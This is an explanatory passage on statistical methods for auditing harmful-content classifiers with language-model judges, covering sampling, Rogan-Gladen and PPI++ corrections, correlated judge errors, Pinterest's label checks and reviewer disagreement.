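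An auditor can estimate how many harmful messages the judge missed by having people read a random sample of the 989,110 it left unmarked. In a sample of 10,000, they should find about one harmful message, which represents about 99 of the unmarked messages. If people also read all 10,890 marked messages, the standard error of the total is about 100 messages. The auditor therefore gets within roughly 20% of the true 1,000 with 20,890 human labels instead of 96,000. Sampling the marked messages too would lower the number of labels to about 15,000. The same judge saves only 7% of the labels when PPI++ combines its verdicts with a simple random human sample, so it is far more useful for choosing what people read.

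There is a 36% chance that the 10,000 negatives contain no harm. By the rule of three, the judge could then have missed up to 297 harmful messages, so its sensitivity is at least 75%.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an automated check that passed all 100 conversations in one batch from a food-ordering chatbot, leaving no flagged conversations for people to confirm. Human review of the same batch found 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help here because it gives zero or a negative number when nothing is flagged. The language model behind the check had often described the defects in its notes, but its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or cart contents under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail decision also didn't use the scores.

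Human annotators also miss defects. In the same study, two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in nine, and both flagged the same eight. If their misses were unrelated, the first annotator found about 89% of the defective conversations (8 of the second's 9) and the second found about 53% (8 of the first's 15). Both figures are probably too high, since two people tend to overlook the same subtle defects.

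### Shared blind spots

If a judge tends to miss the same harm as the classifier, it can distort the recall estimate even after people have removed its false alarms. Suppose the classifier catches 600 of 1,000 harmful messages, and the judge marks 95% of those 600 as harmful but only 50% of the 400 that the classifier missed. The audit then counts 570 catches and 200 misses, so recall appears to be 74% instead of 60%.

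To fix this, the auditor needs the judge's sensitivity separately for flagged and unflagged messages. The overall sensitivity, 77%, isn't enough, because dividing both counts of harmful messages by 0.77 leaves recall unchanged. People can read all 800 flagged messages. For the unflagged messages, they have to read a random sample of those the judge also labelled harmless.

Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of three judges with 99% specificity would have a specificity of 99.97% if their mistakes were unrelated. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

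It is also unclear whether a judge from a different company would share fewer of the classifier's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge, a specialised decision model. These studies mostly concern general tasks, so they don't show how much errors overlap when judging harm. Until someone measures that overlap for a given classifier and judge, agreement between the two is weak evidence that a message is harmless.

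### Carrying a correction to another period or category

Human labels are expensive, and measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result reduces how many are needed. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, explain that every way of doing this requires assuming that something has stayed the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction is valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. The alternative is to assume that a given verdict or score still means the same chance of harm, so that 8% of marked messages are still harmful.

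The table shows both assumptions for the judge above, calibrated when prevalence was 0.10%.

| Change since calibration | Share marked | Estimate with fixed sensitivity and specificity | Estimate with a fixed chance of harm for each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Prevalence doubles to 0.20% | 1.18% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| Specificity falls to 98.9% | 1.19% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

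The first method detects a real doubling but also reports one when the judge has only become a little worse. The second method barely responds to either change. Both changes produce almost the same share of marked messages, so only new human labels can distinguish them.

Wu and Resnick calibrated a toxicity classifier on comments from August 2021 and then estimated weekly toxicity on three platforms during 2022. They give a range of estimates for each week, based on different assumptions, and show that a more accurate classifier makes the estimates less sensitive to a wrong assumption.

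Reusing a correction across groups of items can do even more damage. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate based on one judge's raw verdicts. After both models were corrected with shared error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the 95% interval for its lead over Qwen was entirely below zero.

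The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Rogan-Gladen divides by this quantity, so a mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate more when the quantity is small. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put the right model ahead, but its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too high, and its interval excluded the true value. An auditor who has measured a judge's errors on insults therefore has little reason to trust the same correction for grooming, or for insults in another language.

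### How Pinterest checks its language-model labels

Before Pinterest launches a measurement for a policy, the language model that labels its daily samples must do well enough on a test set labelled by policy experts. Dobi and colleagues also compare the prevalence estimated from the model's labels with an estimate based on the majority vote of three human labels. After launch, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the company repeats the expert test on fresh items.

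In internal tests against expert labels, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 was within about 0.5% of theirs. This suggests that the model could replace an ordinary reviewer, but it doesn't show that either is accurate enough for rare violations. Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives, which they point out matter a lot when violations are rare.

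They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The first rule is sensible but hard to check for rare harm. If measured prevalence is 0.1%, the false-positive limit is 0.01%. To rule out a higher rate, people would have to label about 30,000 harmless items, even if the model flagged none of them. The daily human checks are valuable because they use the same sampling design as the estimate and accumulate over time.

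When prevalence suddenly rises, Pinterest reruns the labelling and sends the most influential positives to experts. This catches false alarms but not missed violations, so Pinterest has to rely on the random human checks to detect whether the model has started missing them.

### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Every correction so far compares the judge with a correct label, but some messages don't have one because careful reviewers who know the policy still disagree. Dobi and colleagues report that their model's false positives are rarely innocent and typically borderline. When popular items keep turning up as positives, experts sort them into false detections, new threats and cases where the policy itself is unclear, and more labels don't help with that last group.

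Reviewers can separate error from disagreement by rereading a disputed message alongside the policy and the whole conversation. If one of them then says "I missed that", it was an error. If they still disagree, the policy doesn't settle the case. A third reviewer can break the tie, as in the Bluesky audit, but the final label then doesn't show that the post was disputed. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the true label as unknown and estimate it. Such a method could estimate what most reviewers would say, but not whether the majority is right.

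The choice of definition can change the results considerably. Suppose most reviewers consider the 1,000 messages in the running example harmful, and four in ten consider another 500 harmful. The classifier flags 100 of those 500. Under the majority definition, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. If the borderline messages also count as harmful, precision rises to 87.5% and recall falls to 47%. An auditor who keeps the individual votes can report both pairs of figures, and the people responsible for the policy can decide which definition they meant.
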